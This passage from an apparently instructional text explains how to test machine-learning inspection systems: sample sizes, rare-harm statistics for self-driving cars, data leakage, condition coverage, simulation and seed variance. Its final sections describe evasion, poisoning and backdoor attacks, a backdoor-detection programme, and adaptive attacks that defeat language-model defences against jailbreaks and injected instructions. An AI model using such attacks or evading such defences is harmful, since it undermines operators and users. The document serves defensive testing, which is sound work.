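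Testing more parts from the same 25 batches would hardly help. As $m$ grows, the information from one batch approaches that of $1/\rho$ independent parts, which is five in this example, so the 25 batches can never be worth more than 125 independent parts. The test needs 149 even with no misses, so no number of parts from those batches could show that the 2% limit is met. Spreading the same 500 parts over 100 batches of five would reduce the design effect to 1.8 and raise the effective sample to about 278.

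The factory has to estimate the correlation $\rho$ from its own results, and five misses are too few to estimate it well. If all five came from one batch, the factory should suspect that $\rho$ is high and, to be cautious, take one part from each of many batches.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose one kind of crack can make a part break and injure someone, and the factory wants to show that the camera misses such a crack less than once per million parts made. By the rule of three, the factory would need three million consecutive parts without such a miss, which is 300 days of output. Someone would have to check every part by a trusted method.

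Kalra and Paddock made this argument about self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If each mile counts as one trial, the number of miles without a death needed to show a rate no higher than that, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.95)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need at least 12.5 years to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers, and longer if anyone died during the test. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. Crashes are more common than deaths, so testing the crash rate takes far fewer miles. Driving 1.6 million miles without a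 crash would show that the cars' crash rate is no higher than the reported rate for human drivers.

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which the company says is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This difference takes fewer miles to detect because these crashes are more common than fatal ones and the reduction is far larger than the 20% that Kalra and Paddock used as an example. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that compared crashes of all kinds using only about 50 million miles, and found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers.

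Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about a car's safety before it is driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who reworked the problem with colleagues, objects that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose a car's true rate of deaths is either half or twice the human rate, and its developers are 90% sure that it is half. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be about 98% sure. Had they started at 50%, they would reach only 84%. The same miles can therefore support different conclusions, depending on how confident the developers were beforehand. The researcher agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

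Developers now rely on several kinds of evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether to release a new version of its self-driving system. One tests how well the car avoids collisions that other road users initiate, compared with a reference model of driver behaviour. Another predicts the collision rate from real collisions and from near misses replayed in simulation. Others cover cybersecurity, hazard analysis and monitoring on the road. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation and approves each version only for particular places, up to a maximum mileage.

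Simulation also lets developers study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The method can't cover crashes that only a self-driving car would cause, since no human driver has had one.

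Combining evidence in this way has the drawback of making the resulting claim harder to fail. Favarò and colleagues publish Waymo's criteria but not its targets, and the company uses judgement to weigh the twelve results together. Lonkar's separate limits would rule out trading one result against another, although Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a release before. Regulators have nonetheless taken a similar route. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for these vehicles require audited safety management, credible simulations, track tests, trials on real roads and monitoring after deployment. A GlobalAutoRegs record of the negotiations describes the draft rules as relying more on such evidence than on strict pass/fail tests.

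The factory can also avoid testing three million parts by estimating separately how often the dangerous crack occurs and how often the system misses it. If past output shows that the crack occurs in one part in 10,000, a miss rate of 1% on cracked parts gives one dangerous miss per million parts. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% takes 299 cracked parts with no misses, and engineers can crack parts on purpose. The conclusion depends on the artificial cracks resembling real ones and on real cracks not becoming more common.

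### Conditions that nobody sampled

A larger sample reduces uncertainty only about the conditions it covers. Suppose 5% of defective parts come from a night shift that uses different lamps, and the lab tested none of them. For all anyone knows, the camera misses every one. If the upper bound for the other 95% is 1%, the most the factory can say about the overall miss rate is that it is below

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% = 5.95\%$$

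Testing a million more daytime parts would reduce this to 5% at best. The factory has to test parts from the night shift or exclude the shift from its claim.

A condition with only a few test cases is nearly as bad. In the example from the first section, the camera missed 2 of 400 matt parts and 3 of 100 glossy ones. The upper bound is 1.6% for matt parts but 7.6% for glossy ones, so the lab has shown that the camera meets the 2% limit only for matt parts. Making a separate claim for each combination of conditions quickly increases the number of defective parts needed. Two finishes, two shifts and two types of lamp make eight combinations, which would take at least 1,192 defective parts at 149 each.

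The same limit applies to Waymo's 271.3 million miles. None of the cities in its data has appreciable snowfall, so the miles provide no evidence about driving in snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. An engineer on a mailing list worked out from Kalra and Paddock's graph that about a million miles would settle the question for crashes. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that this holds only if the miles are driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers' miles.

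Smith and colleagues also recommend comparing lab photographs with live ones, which can reveal a shift or lamp missing from the lab set. But nobody can sample next month's parts, so the six months in the factory's claim are a judgement about how fast the line changes. The factory can check that judgement only by testing some parts as it makes them.

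## Building tests that resemble the place of use

Engineers cannot photograph next month's parts, but they can test the model on things that were not in its training data, since next month's photographs will also contain such things. The easiest way is to split existing data into training and test sets by whatever will be new in use. Engineers can then photograph parts under deliberately varied conditions, and finally simulate the conditions they cannot safely create on the line.

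### Splitting by what will be new

Many teams split their photographs at random. Suppose a lab photographs every part from ten sides and holds back a random fifth of the photographs for testing. About 89% of the parts will then have photographs in both the training and test sets. Engineers prevent this form of data leakage by assigning each group of related photographs to a single set.

The right group to hold back depends on what the factory wants to claim. If new batches will come from the same suppliers, the engineers should hold back whole batches. If the factory may add a supplier, they should hold back every part from one supplier. If it plans a second line, they should hold back every part from one line. To support a claim about the next six months, they should train on older photographs and test on the newest. This kind of test revealed the decline in Jourdan and colleagues' gas-sensor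 models.

A split can also be too strict. A factory that will keep the same three suppliers gains little from holding out one supplier's data for testing. The test would measure how the model performs on an unfamiliar supplier, which the factory will not have, and the model would be trained on data from only two suppliers.

### A network that recognised individual bearings

Research on bearings shows how misleading a plausible split can be. A bearing is a pair of steel rings with balls between them that lets a shaft turn smoothly. Factories use vibration sensors to detect damaged bearings before they fail. Many researchers test their models on recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), where technicians cut small faults into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball, and ran each damaged bearing at four motor loads.

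Splitting these recordings by load changes the operating conditions between training and testing, but it puts the same bearings in both sets, because each bearing ran at all four loads. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. They trained a neural network on three recordings, one for each type of fault, all with the same load and fault size. Its AUROC, averaged over the three fault types, was 99.96% on the same three bearings at the other loads and 64.3% on bearings that were not in the training set.

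Vieira and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and changed only the test set. Earlier comparisons had usually retrained the model for each split, so holding back bearings left fewer to train on, which lowers the score by itself.

The network did well on familiar bearings because each bearing has small irregularities that affect its vibration at every load. Only one training bearing had an inner-ring fault, so the network could identify it by either the fault or the bearing's own irregularities. Vieira and colleagues examined a version trained on the raw vibration signal, looking at the 15 internal features that contributed most to identifying each type of fault. Recordings of one bearing produced similar features at all four loads, while other bearings with the same type of fault often produced different ones. The network had still learned something general about inner-ring faults,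 which it detected on unseen bearings with an AUROC of 94.8%, but its AUROC for outer-ring faults was 53.9%, barely better than chance.

Recognising bearings may not explain the whole 36-point gap, because each damaged CWRU bearing has only one fault size, so the unseen bearings in this test also had fault sizes that were absent from the training data. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) criticises training on a single fault size as unrealistic, because faults in practice come in many sizes. It cites a study by Hendriks and colleagues in which accuracy was 95% with a split by load and 53% with a split by fault size. Splitting by fault size also puts different damaged bearings in the training and test sets, so either the new sizes or the new bearings could explain that drop.

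Two other datasets help separate the effect of leakage from that of fault severity. Vieira and colleagues divided naturally worn bearings from Paderborn University at random instead of by fault size. The network scored 92.3% when the test included its training bearings under a new operating condition, and 61.3% on unseen bearings only. With the University of Ottawa data, they left severe faults out of training and put the same number of them in both tests, so severity can't explain the difference between the two scores. The network scored 94.2% when the test included training bearings and 90.2% when it did not. Leakage inflated the score in both datasets, but by much less in the Ottawa data, which has more distinct examples of faults to learn from.

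Leakage can also lead a factory to choose the worse model. Vieira and colleagues simulated bearings with three readings that depended on the fault and one that identified the individual bearing. Each fault reading averaged 1.5 units higher in a faulty bearing, with random noise of one unit. The best possible rule for bearings it has never met averages the three readings, and it is right with probability

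$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \approx 90.3\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Logistic regression, which weighs all the readings at once, scored above this limit on its training bearings, so it must have been using the bearings' identities. A small decision tree scored lower on the training bearings but did better on new ones once training covered at least four.

Leaky splits remain common in this field. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not explain its split. Seventeen of the 18 reported results above 97%.

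Factories often don't record which bearing is installed where, so Vieira and colleagues suggest holding back all recordings from some sensors for testing. A sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so holding back groups of nearby sensors or whole machines is safer. Engineers should also split the data before they calculate anything from it. If they adjust brightness using the average of all photographs, or make altered copies of the photographs before splitting, information from the test set reaches the training set.

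The bearing study is also relevant to how to spend a data-collection budget. With the amount of training held constant, scores on unseen bearings rose as the training data covered more bearings. For the inspection camera, a thousand photographs from 50 batches are probably more useful than a thousand from five.

### A table of conditions

Even a good split contains only the conditions that occurred while the lab was collecting data. To add others, an engineer can dim a lamp, tilt the camera or speed up the belt outside working hours, and photograph the same known defective parts each time. Because the parts stay the same, any defect that the system detects in bright light but misses in dim light shows the effect of the lighting. *RobustMAD* (2026), a test for inspection models that answer questions about photographs, similarly repeats its questions with motion blur and low light, two problems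 typical of moving assembly lines.

The engineers should then report the results for each condition separately. Suppose they test 500 defective parts and get the results below. The last two columns give the share of each shift's defective parts that pass the camera in each kind of light.

| Lighting | Defective parts tested | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
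| Bright | 400 | 4 | 1% | 2.3% | 90% | 40% |
| Dim | 100 | 8 | 8% | 14% | 10% | 60% |

The overall result is 12 misses in 500, or 2.4%, but this figure describes neither shift. It depends on the lab's choice to test four times as many parts in bright light as in dim. To estimate the miss rate $m$ for a real shift, engineers weight the miss rate $m_c$ in each condition $c$ by that condition's share $w_c$ of the shift's defective parts:

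$$m = \sum_c w_c\, m_c$$

For the day shift this gives $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 1.7\%$, which is under the factory's 2% limit. For the night shift it gives $0.4 \times 1\% + 0.6 \times 8\% = 5.2\%$. The estimate stays within the limit if at most one in seven defective parts passes in dim light.

Reweighting lets a factory predict the effect of a new shift pattern without testing again, but it works only if the miss rate within each condition stays the same, and it can't correct for a condition missing from the table. The estimate for the night shift is also less certain than it looks, because it depends mostly on 100 parts. Testing 250 parts in each kind of light would have served the factory better, even though neither shift has that mix.

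*Reproducing INP-Former* gives an example of how averages hide failures. INP-Former is a detector that summarises the normal regions of a photograph as a few "prototypes" and flags whatever doesn't fit them. A version with one prototype lost 6.7 points of AUROC for whole photographs under one lighting change and 0.2 under another, and gained 0.7 when the photographs were overexposed. Which version was better also depended on the lighting. The one-prototype version was 1.1 points ahead of the standard six-prototype version under regular lighting, but 3.1 points behind under the most damaging lighting.

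The loss of 6.7 points is an average over seven products. The scores for cans and fabric rose under that lighting, so the other five products lost about 12 points on average. These figures come from one training run with only 4 to 12 photographs of good parts per product and condition, so any one of them could be off by several points. A factory can still use them to decide which products and lamps to test more thoroughly.

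### Combining conditions

A camera may work in dim light and with glossy parts separately but fail when the two occur together. Three lamp settings, three suppliers, two finishes and two belt speeds give 36 combinations to test.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of values rather than all 36 combinations. Each test run sets all four factors, so it covers six pairs. Nine well-chosen runs can cover all 37 pairs in this example. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) works through a case of the same size in which two of the 36 combinations are ruled out, and nine of the remaining 34 cover every valid pair.

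As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, the method assumes that most failures need only a few factors to act together. It could miss a failure that appears only with dim light, a glossy finish and a fast belt. Engineers can also cover every set of three values, but this takes more runs.

Covering many conditions also doesn't guarantee finding many failures. *M³-Test* (2026), which applies joint disturbances to models that answer questions about images, therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes instead of by coverage alone. Nine runs with a few parts each also can't establish a miss rate, which would take 149 defective parts per combination, or 1,341 in total. A plan that needs fewer parts is to test a few per combination to find the weak combinations, and then test the worst ones on enough fresh parts to establish their miss rates.

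According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), guidance from the European aviation safety agency, EASA, calls for evidence that tests cover the whole "operational design domain", meaning the stated operating conditions. The paper's method divides each condition into ranges, lists the combinations and removes those that are physically impossible. It also lets engineers leave out combinations that they consider implausible or less important for safety. This is riskier, because they may misjudge what is plausible.

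### Adding disturbances to recorded data

Engineers can also alter data they have already recorded. *Towards a Unified and Robust Data-Driven Approach* (Benedick, 2022), a dissertation written with the component maker Cebi Luxembourg, gives two reasons to do so: creating real faults in a plant could stop production, and a company should know a model's limits before installing it.

Benedick imitated two network problems that can affect sensor readings. In one, readings arrive in the wrong order, so he swapped up to 20% of the values in each recording with others up to ten places away. In the other, readings go missing, so he deleted values and filled each gap with the average of its neighbours. He tested both kinds of altered data on models that had scored above 90% on undisturbed data.

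Two kinds of neural network, ResNet and FCN, lost about 10 points of accuracy on average, and about 30 in the worst case, when 5% of the values changed places over a short distance. Three other kinds lost only 3 to 5 points at worst. However, these three had reached 90% on at most seven of the 13 datasets, while Benedick tested ResNet on all 13 and FCN on 12, so the three may look more robust than they are. Missing values barely affected most models, which Benedick attributes to the step that fills the gaps. A factory should therefore test the whole system, including any software that cleans the data.

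A photograph edited to imitate a condition may differ from one taken under that condition. Darkening every pixel by half, for example, doesn't move the reflections on a curved part as repositioning a lamp would. Engineers can check for such differences by photographing 50 parts under a dimmed lamp and comparing the results with those from software-darkened photographs of the same parts. If the camera misses many more parts under the dimmed lamp, the artificial test is too easy.

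The same problem affects artificial defects. The Paderborn dataset includes bearings that technicians damaged on purpose and bearings that wore out in use. Its creators found that models trained on the artificial damage did poorly on the natural kind, according to Vieira and colleagues. Engineers who crack parts on purpose to get enough test cases should include at least some parts that cracked in use, and compare the miss rates for the two groups.

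### Simulation and its own error

Some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a burst hose spraying hot oil near the camera. A simulator can produce thousands of pictures of such an event, but its error adds to the uncertainty that already comes from testing a limited number of cases.

Suppose the camera misses 3% of a million simulated defective parts. The sampling error is negligible, at about 0.03 percentage points either way. But if engineers test the camera under a condition they can create both in the simulator and on the line, and it misses 3% of defective parts in the simulator and 5% on the line, the simulator is off by two points. Simulating another million parts would not reduce that error. The engineers also can't assume the error is the same for the oil spray, because the physics is different. Comparing the simulator with reality under several conditions,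 including some similar to the oil spray, would give them a better idea of how large the error could be.

Simulated cases can also be invalid, for example if a part passes through the clamp that holds it. *WM-Cov* (2026) is a method for judging tests of self-driving cars in simulators built on learned models of the world. For each case, it records whether the outcome is admissible as evidence, along with the setting, the type of risk and the kind of failure. It then calculates what share of the categories, and of selected pairs of categories, the tests have covered. A factory could also check validity first, because an invalid picture provides no evidence about the camera, whether or not the camera gets it right.

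### Models that tie on the ordinary test

A random number called the seed determines things like the order in which a model sees its training examples, so training twice on the same data with different seeds gives two different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such models can score equally well on the ordinary test and still behave differently in use. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data. In one experiment, 50 models trained in the same way had nearly equal scores on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied widely on corrupted ones. In another, models that diagnosed eye disease from photographs of the retina performed differently on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

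Later work has found larger gaps. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser six times, changing only the seed. The share of words the six versions got wrong varied by no more than 0.04 percentage points on held-back recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. The version that did best on the training source did worst on the other collection. A model with a larger language component showed the same pattern, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points over three seeds. The study covers only English speech, so the size of the effect on inspection cameras is unknown.

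A factory should therefore train several versions of the camera's model and compare them on the table of conditions. The best version may have come out ahead by chance, so the engineers should test it again on fresh parts. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an experiment by Jordan in which random seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second. The factory also needs to repeat the comparison after retraining, because the new model may handle dim light worse than the old one even if its ordinary score is unchanged.

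Chance in training also makes it harder to say that one training method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add it to the usual standard error for medical image models:

$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{test}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

Here $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations of each method's score across seeds. A larger test set shrinks only the first term. If both standard deviations are one percentage point, which is typical of the studies they cite, even an infinitely large test set leaves a standard error of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$ points. One method would then have to beat the other by about 2.3 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. A factory needs to allow for this variation across seeds when a supplier claims that a new training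 method is one point better, but not when it measures the miss rate of the exact model it will install.

### Finding conditions that nobody listed

These tests cover only conditions that someone has thought of. D'Amour and colleagues themselves call designing stress tests that cover possible failures well "a major challenge", in a passage quoted in Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*. The engineers who built the denim-sewing robot could have tested every combination of reach, clearance and cycle time without discovering that humidity makes fabric curl.

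*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes systematic ways to cover the situations that matter for a self-driving car, since nobody can list every situation it may meet. One is the classification tree, which the car industry uses widely. For an inspection camera, engineers might start with branches for the part being inspected, the light, the camera and the people, and divide each into smaller classes. The camera branch would include its angle, dirt on the lens, vibration and heat. Combinatorial testing then combines values from different branches, producing cases that engineers might not have thought to try.

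Incident records can add whole branches of conditions to test. Maintenance logs, customer returns and notes about stopped lines describe conditions that have already caused trouble, sometimes before the factory had a camera. But these records have gaps too, because some events are logged too vaguely to be useful, like those the operators entered as "random stoppage" to save time.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps, particularly if the engineers ask about specific events rather than whether the system works well. They might ask what happened the last time the camera rejected a run of good parts, what people did about it, and what changes between summer and winter. Night staff, cleaners and maintenance workers see conditions that the day shift doesn't, and one of them may know that the lens fogs up when someone opens the loading door on a cold morning.

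The factory can check its list of conditions against later incidents. If six of the next ten incidents involve conditions already on the list, the engineers should add the conditions behind the other four to the next test. The check is crude because it counts only the failures that someone noticed.

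## Testing against attacks that nobody has listed

A list of test conditions can cover dim lamps and fogged lenses because these occur whether or not anyone wants the camera to fail. An attacker wants it to fail and will look for whatever the list leaves out. How often a failure happened in the past is therefore a poor guide to how often it will happen once someone benefits from causing it.

Suppose a supplier wants to sell cracked parts to the factory, and each new way of disguising a crack has a 1% chance of getting past the camera. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

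$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$, and for 300 attempts it is 95%. To keep the chance over 100 attempts down to 1%, the factory would need a camera that each disguise has only a 0.01% chance of fooling. The supplier can also reuse a disguise that works, as with the crack-hiding polish in the first section.

Real attempts are not independent. The 63% figure is too high in that similar disguises tend to fail together, but too low in that a supplier who learns from each failure will do better than chance. How much the supplier can learn depends on their access to the inspection software. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier without any knowledge of how it works, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries. A supplier who sends one delivery a week would need 19 years to make 1,000 attempts, while someone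 who can run photographs through the software could make them in an evening.

### A threat model for the inspection camera

Before testing, the factory needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An extortionist may want to stop the line, a supplier may want bad parts to pass, and a competitor may want to copy the model. Their knowledge can range from the complete design (a white-box attack) to only what ordinary use reveals (a black-box attack). The table lists what each attacker could change and a check that would still work if the attacker had succeeded.

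| Component | Who might reach it | What could happen | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (parts, light, photographs) | Parts supplier, people beside the line | Cracked parts pass, or the camera rejects good ones | Inspection of some passed parts by hand |
| Training labels | Labelling contractor, line staff | The next model learns to accept a certain flaw | A second person relabels a sample |
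| Model file | Model supplier, IT staff | Someone swaps in an altered model | Comparison with a fingerprint of the approved file |
| Decision threshold | Anyone with access to the settings | More defective parts pass, with no change to the model | Known defective parts, run through the camera |
| Supplier software | Software vendor, or an intruder at the vendor | Results change after the model has produced them | Comparison with results from a separate computer |
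| Operator accounts | Anyone with a stolen or shared password | Any change that the account permits | A log of changes on another machine |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can't reveal a fault that was already in the model when the factory approved it.

An attacker can change a threshold or steal a password without any knowledge of machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to older cybersecurity taxonomies, so a factory that based its threat model only on their report would overlook some of the easiest attacks. Their taxonomy is more useful for attacks that exploit how a model learns, chiefly evasion, poisoning and backdoors.

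**Evasion** changes the input to a trained model. For an inspection camera that scores how unusual each part looks, *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) defines the attack as either lowering the score of a defective part or raising the score of a good one. Raising scores could stop a production line without damaging any parts. Research usually limits the attacker to changes too small for a person to notice, but this limit matters little in a factory where nobody looks at most of the parts. An attacker there can use a visible mark, as long as it works from the camera's angles and in its lighting.

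Real attackers often choose simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 evasion attempts that used cropping, masking or blurring instead of mathematical optimisation. An attacker can also exploit a shortcut that the model learned by accident. If the camera from the first section had learned to detect dull metal instead of cracks, a supplier could get cracked metal past it by polishing the surface.

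**Poisoning** corrupts the training data or the model itself. Ordinary tests usually reveal poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, but they can miss targeted poisoning, which affects only a few chosen cases and barely changes the average score. Retraining gives attackers a chance to poison a model. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of software that detects attacks on industrial plants, which engineers often retrain on recent data because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who controls a sensor while that data is being collected can feed in false readings, and the retrained software may then treat a real attack as normal.

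Brintrup and colleagues invented the stock-counting example in the first section, where poisoned data led a company to order parts it already had, so it does not show that such an attack has happened in a factory. Vassilev and colleagues list documented cases involving a chatbot, an email spam filter and a service that classifies malicious software, all of which kept learning from data that outsiders could supply. An inspection camera that retrains on every delivery would have the same weakness. Brintrup and colleagues also cite a demonstration closer to manufacturing, in which a few wrong labels corrupted a self-learning 3D printer.

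A model with a **backdoor** behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. For example, an inspection camera with a backdoor might detect every kind of crack except on parts marked with a small ink dot. A lab could test 50,000 defective parts and miss the backdoor if none of them had the dot. The attacker usually needs access to the training data to plant the backdoor, and to later inputs to add the trigger. A parts supplier who also provides labelled photographs of its own parts has both.

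### Attack types withheld from the developers

If developers know which attacks a test contains, they can prepare for only those. One remedy is to withhold some types of attack until the developers have finished. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used this design on 48 models that sorted photographs into 100 classes. They used adversarial training, which adds attacked photographs with the correct labels to the training data, and then measured how well this protected the models against other attacks.

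They tested each attack $A$ at six strengths and compared the model's accuracy with the best that adversarial training against that same attack had achieved:

$$\text{Score}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of this model at strength } k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy of specially trained models at strength } k}$$

A score of 100 means that the model does as well against an attack as models trained for that attack. The table shows three models. The known attack may change every pixel, but only by a small fixed amount. The six withheld attacks include warping the picture and adding fog or snow, with each flake or patch of fog adjusted to do the most harm.

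| Training against the known attack | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Score on the known attack | Mean score on six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Strong | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |

Moderate training improved results on every measure of attack but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Stronger training raised the score on the known attack by another 17 points, but it lowered the mean score on the withheld attacks and further reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. A buyer who saw only the results for the known attack would have chosen the strongly trained model.

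The strength of an attack matters too. One model seemed to resist warping when the distortion was slight but failed when it was larger. Testing many attacks at many strengths takes substantial resources. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to such attacks, notes that the makers of a set of 18 attacks used only eight of them, at three strengths, to keep testing on a large image collection practical. It adds that there is little theory to predict when protection will carry over to a new attack, so developers can't replace this testing with calculation.

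*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this kind, a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Testers led by NIST built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams wrote software to identify those models. Some of the software looked for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. Other software worked backwards from a model to find a trigger that would change its answers, which was more successful but took more computing.

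The teams never saw the models in the official test. They sent NIST their software in a sealed package, and NIST ran it on machines with no network connection. NIST also held back another set of models for testing the best entries. Software from a team that had gradually learned the official test set by submitting many versions would have done much better on that set than on the held-back one. The testers found no sign of this in the teams they examined.

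The testers ran entries from each of three rounds on models from the other two to see whether the software worked on unfamiliar backdoors. One team's software did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's entries worked on a wider range of models with each round. Exposure to varied attacks apparently helped that team, but a high score in one round was weak evidence that a team's software would do well in the next. False alarms were a problem throughout, since a badly trained model can look much like one with a backdoor.

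A factory could run a small version of this test. An independent team would choose five ways of altering parts or lighting, describe two of them to the camera's developers and keep the other three secret. If the camera misses 2% of defective parts under the two known alterations and 30% under the others, the developers have prepared it for the examples they were given but not for the wider threat. A good result on all five still wouldn't show how the camera handles alterations that the team didn't think of. Once the developers have seen the results, the three secret alterations would also no longer be a useful test of later versions.

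### Testers who adapt to the defence

A withheld attack is fixed before the test begins, but a real attacker can study the defence and adapt the attack to it. Security researchers imitate this with adaptive attacks, which they design using knowledge of the defence. The attacker makes several attempts, sees which came closest to working, builds new attempts from those, and repeats.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. The defences protect large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from users who try to obtain forbidden material and from outsiders who hide instructions in text that the model will read. In the tests originally reported for most of these defences, attacks almost never succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

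Two of the defences rearrange or mark the text that the model receives so that it keeps to its user's request. A fixed collection of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, which trained a model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96% with the adaptive search. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time.

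Attackers did not always need to know how a defence worked. One defence runs the model twice, with different instructions, and checks for suspicious similarities between the runs. The search defeated it 95% of the time with full knowledge of this mechanism and 76% of the time without any explicit knowledge of it, so keeping the design secret offered only limited protection.

Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, the people collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The effort was unequal, since one success among hundreds of people was enough. The result still suggests that a factory should use human testers as well as software, particularly people who know the parts and the line.

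Defences for image models have a similar record to those for language models, although the language-model results don't give a failure rate for inspection cameras. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs and another that defeated 13 defences. In both fields, developers had often tested against attacks that weren't designed for their particular defence.

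Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. A filter that a well-funded team can bypass may still stop a supplier with a tin of polish. The factory should therefore set the testers' budget according to its threat model. It might give two people three weeks, the camera's full documentation and 1,000 attempts, and report those limits along with the result. If they find no successful attack, the factory has learned that this much effort was not enough, but a more determined attacker might still succeed.

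Someone also has to check that each apparently successful attack is real. Nasr and colleagues did this by hand, because attacks can fool automated graders too. If a tester polishes away a scratch, the part is now good and the camera is right to pass it. An independent inspector should therefore confirm that the defect is still there before anyone counts a miss.

### What certified robustness guarantees

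Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. For a single photograph, a certificate gives a distance within which no change to the pixels can alter the model's answer.

A common method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most frequent answer. If someone changes the original slightly, the new set of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't move far. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified distance as

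$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ is a lower confidence bound on the share of copies that get the most frequent answer, $p_2$ is an upper bound on the share for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Since $p_1$ and $p_2$ come from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. Other methods give exact guarantees by tracing ranges of pixel values through the network, but they need much more computation for large models.

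With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_1 = 99\%$ and $p_2 = 1\%$, the certified distance is about 0.58, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In a greyscale photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1, an attacker who changed all 65,536 pixels equally could change each by only about 0.002 and stay within this distance. That is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Turning a single black pixel white is a distance of 1, which is outside the guarantee. Dimming the lamp by 10% would change a mid-grey picture by about 12.8, or 22 times the certified distance.

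This certificate therefore protects against someone who intercepts the digital photographs and makes nearly invisible changes to them, but it offers no guarantee against a supplier who puts a sticker on a part. Cullen and colleagues add that such certificates are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images, and that backdoors are a separate problem. A certificate for the model's answer also doesn't help if an intruder can overwrite the answer afterwards.

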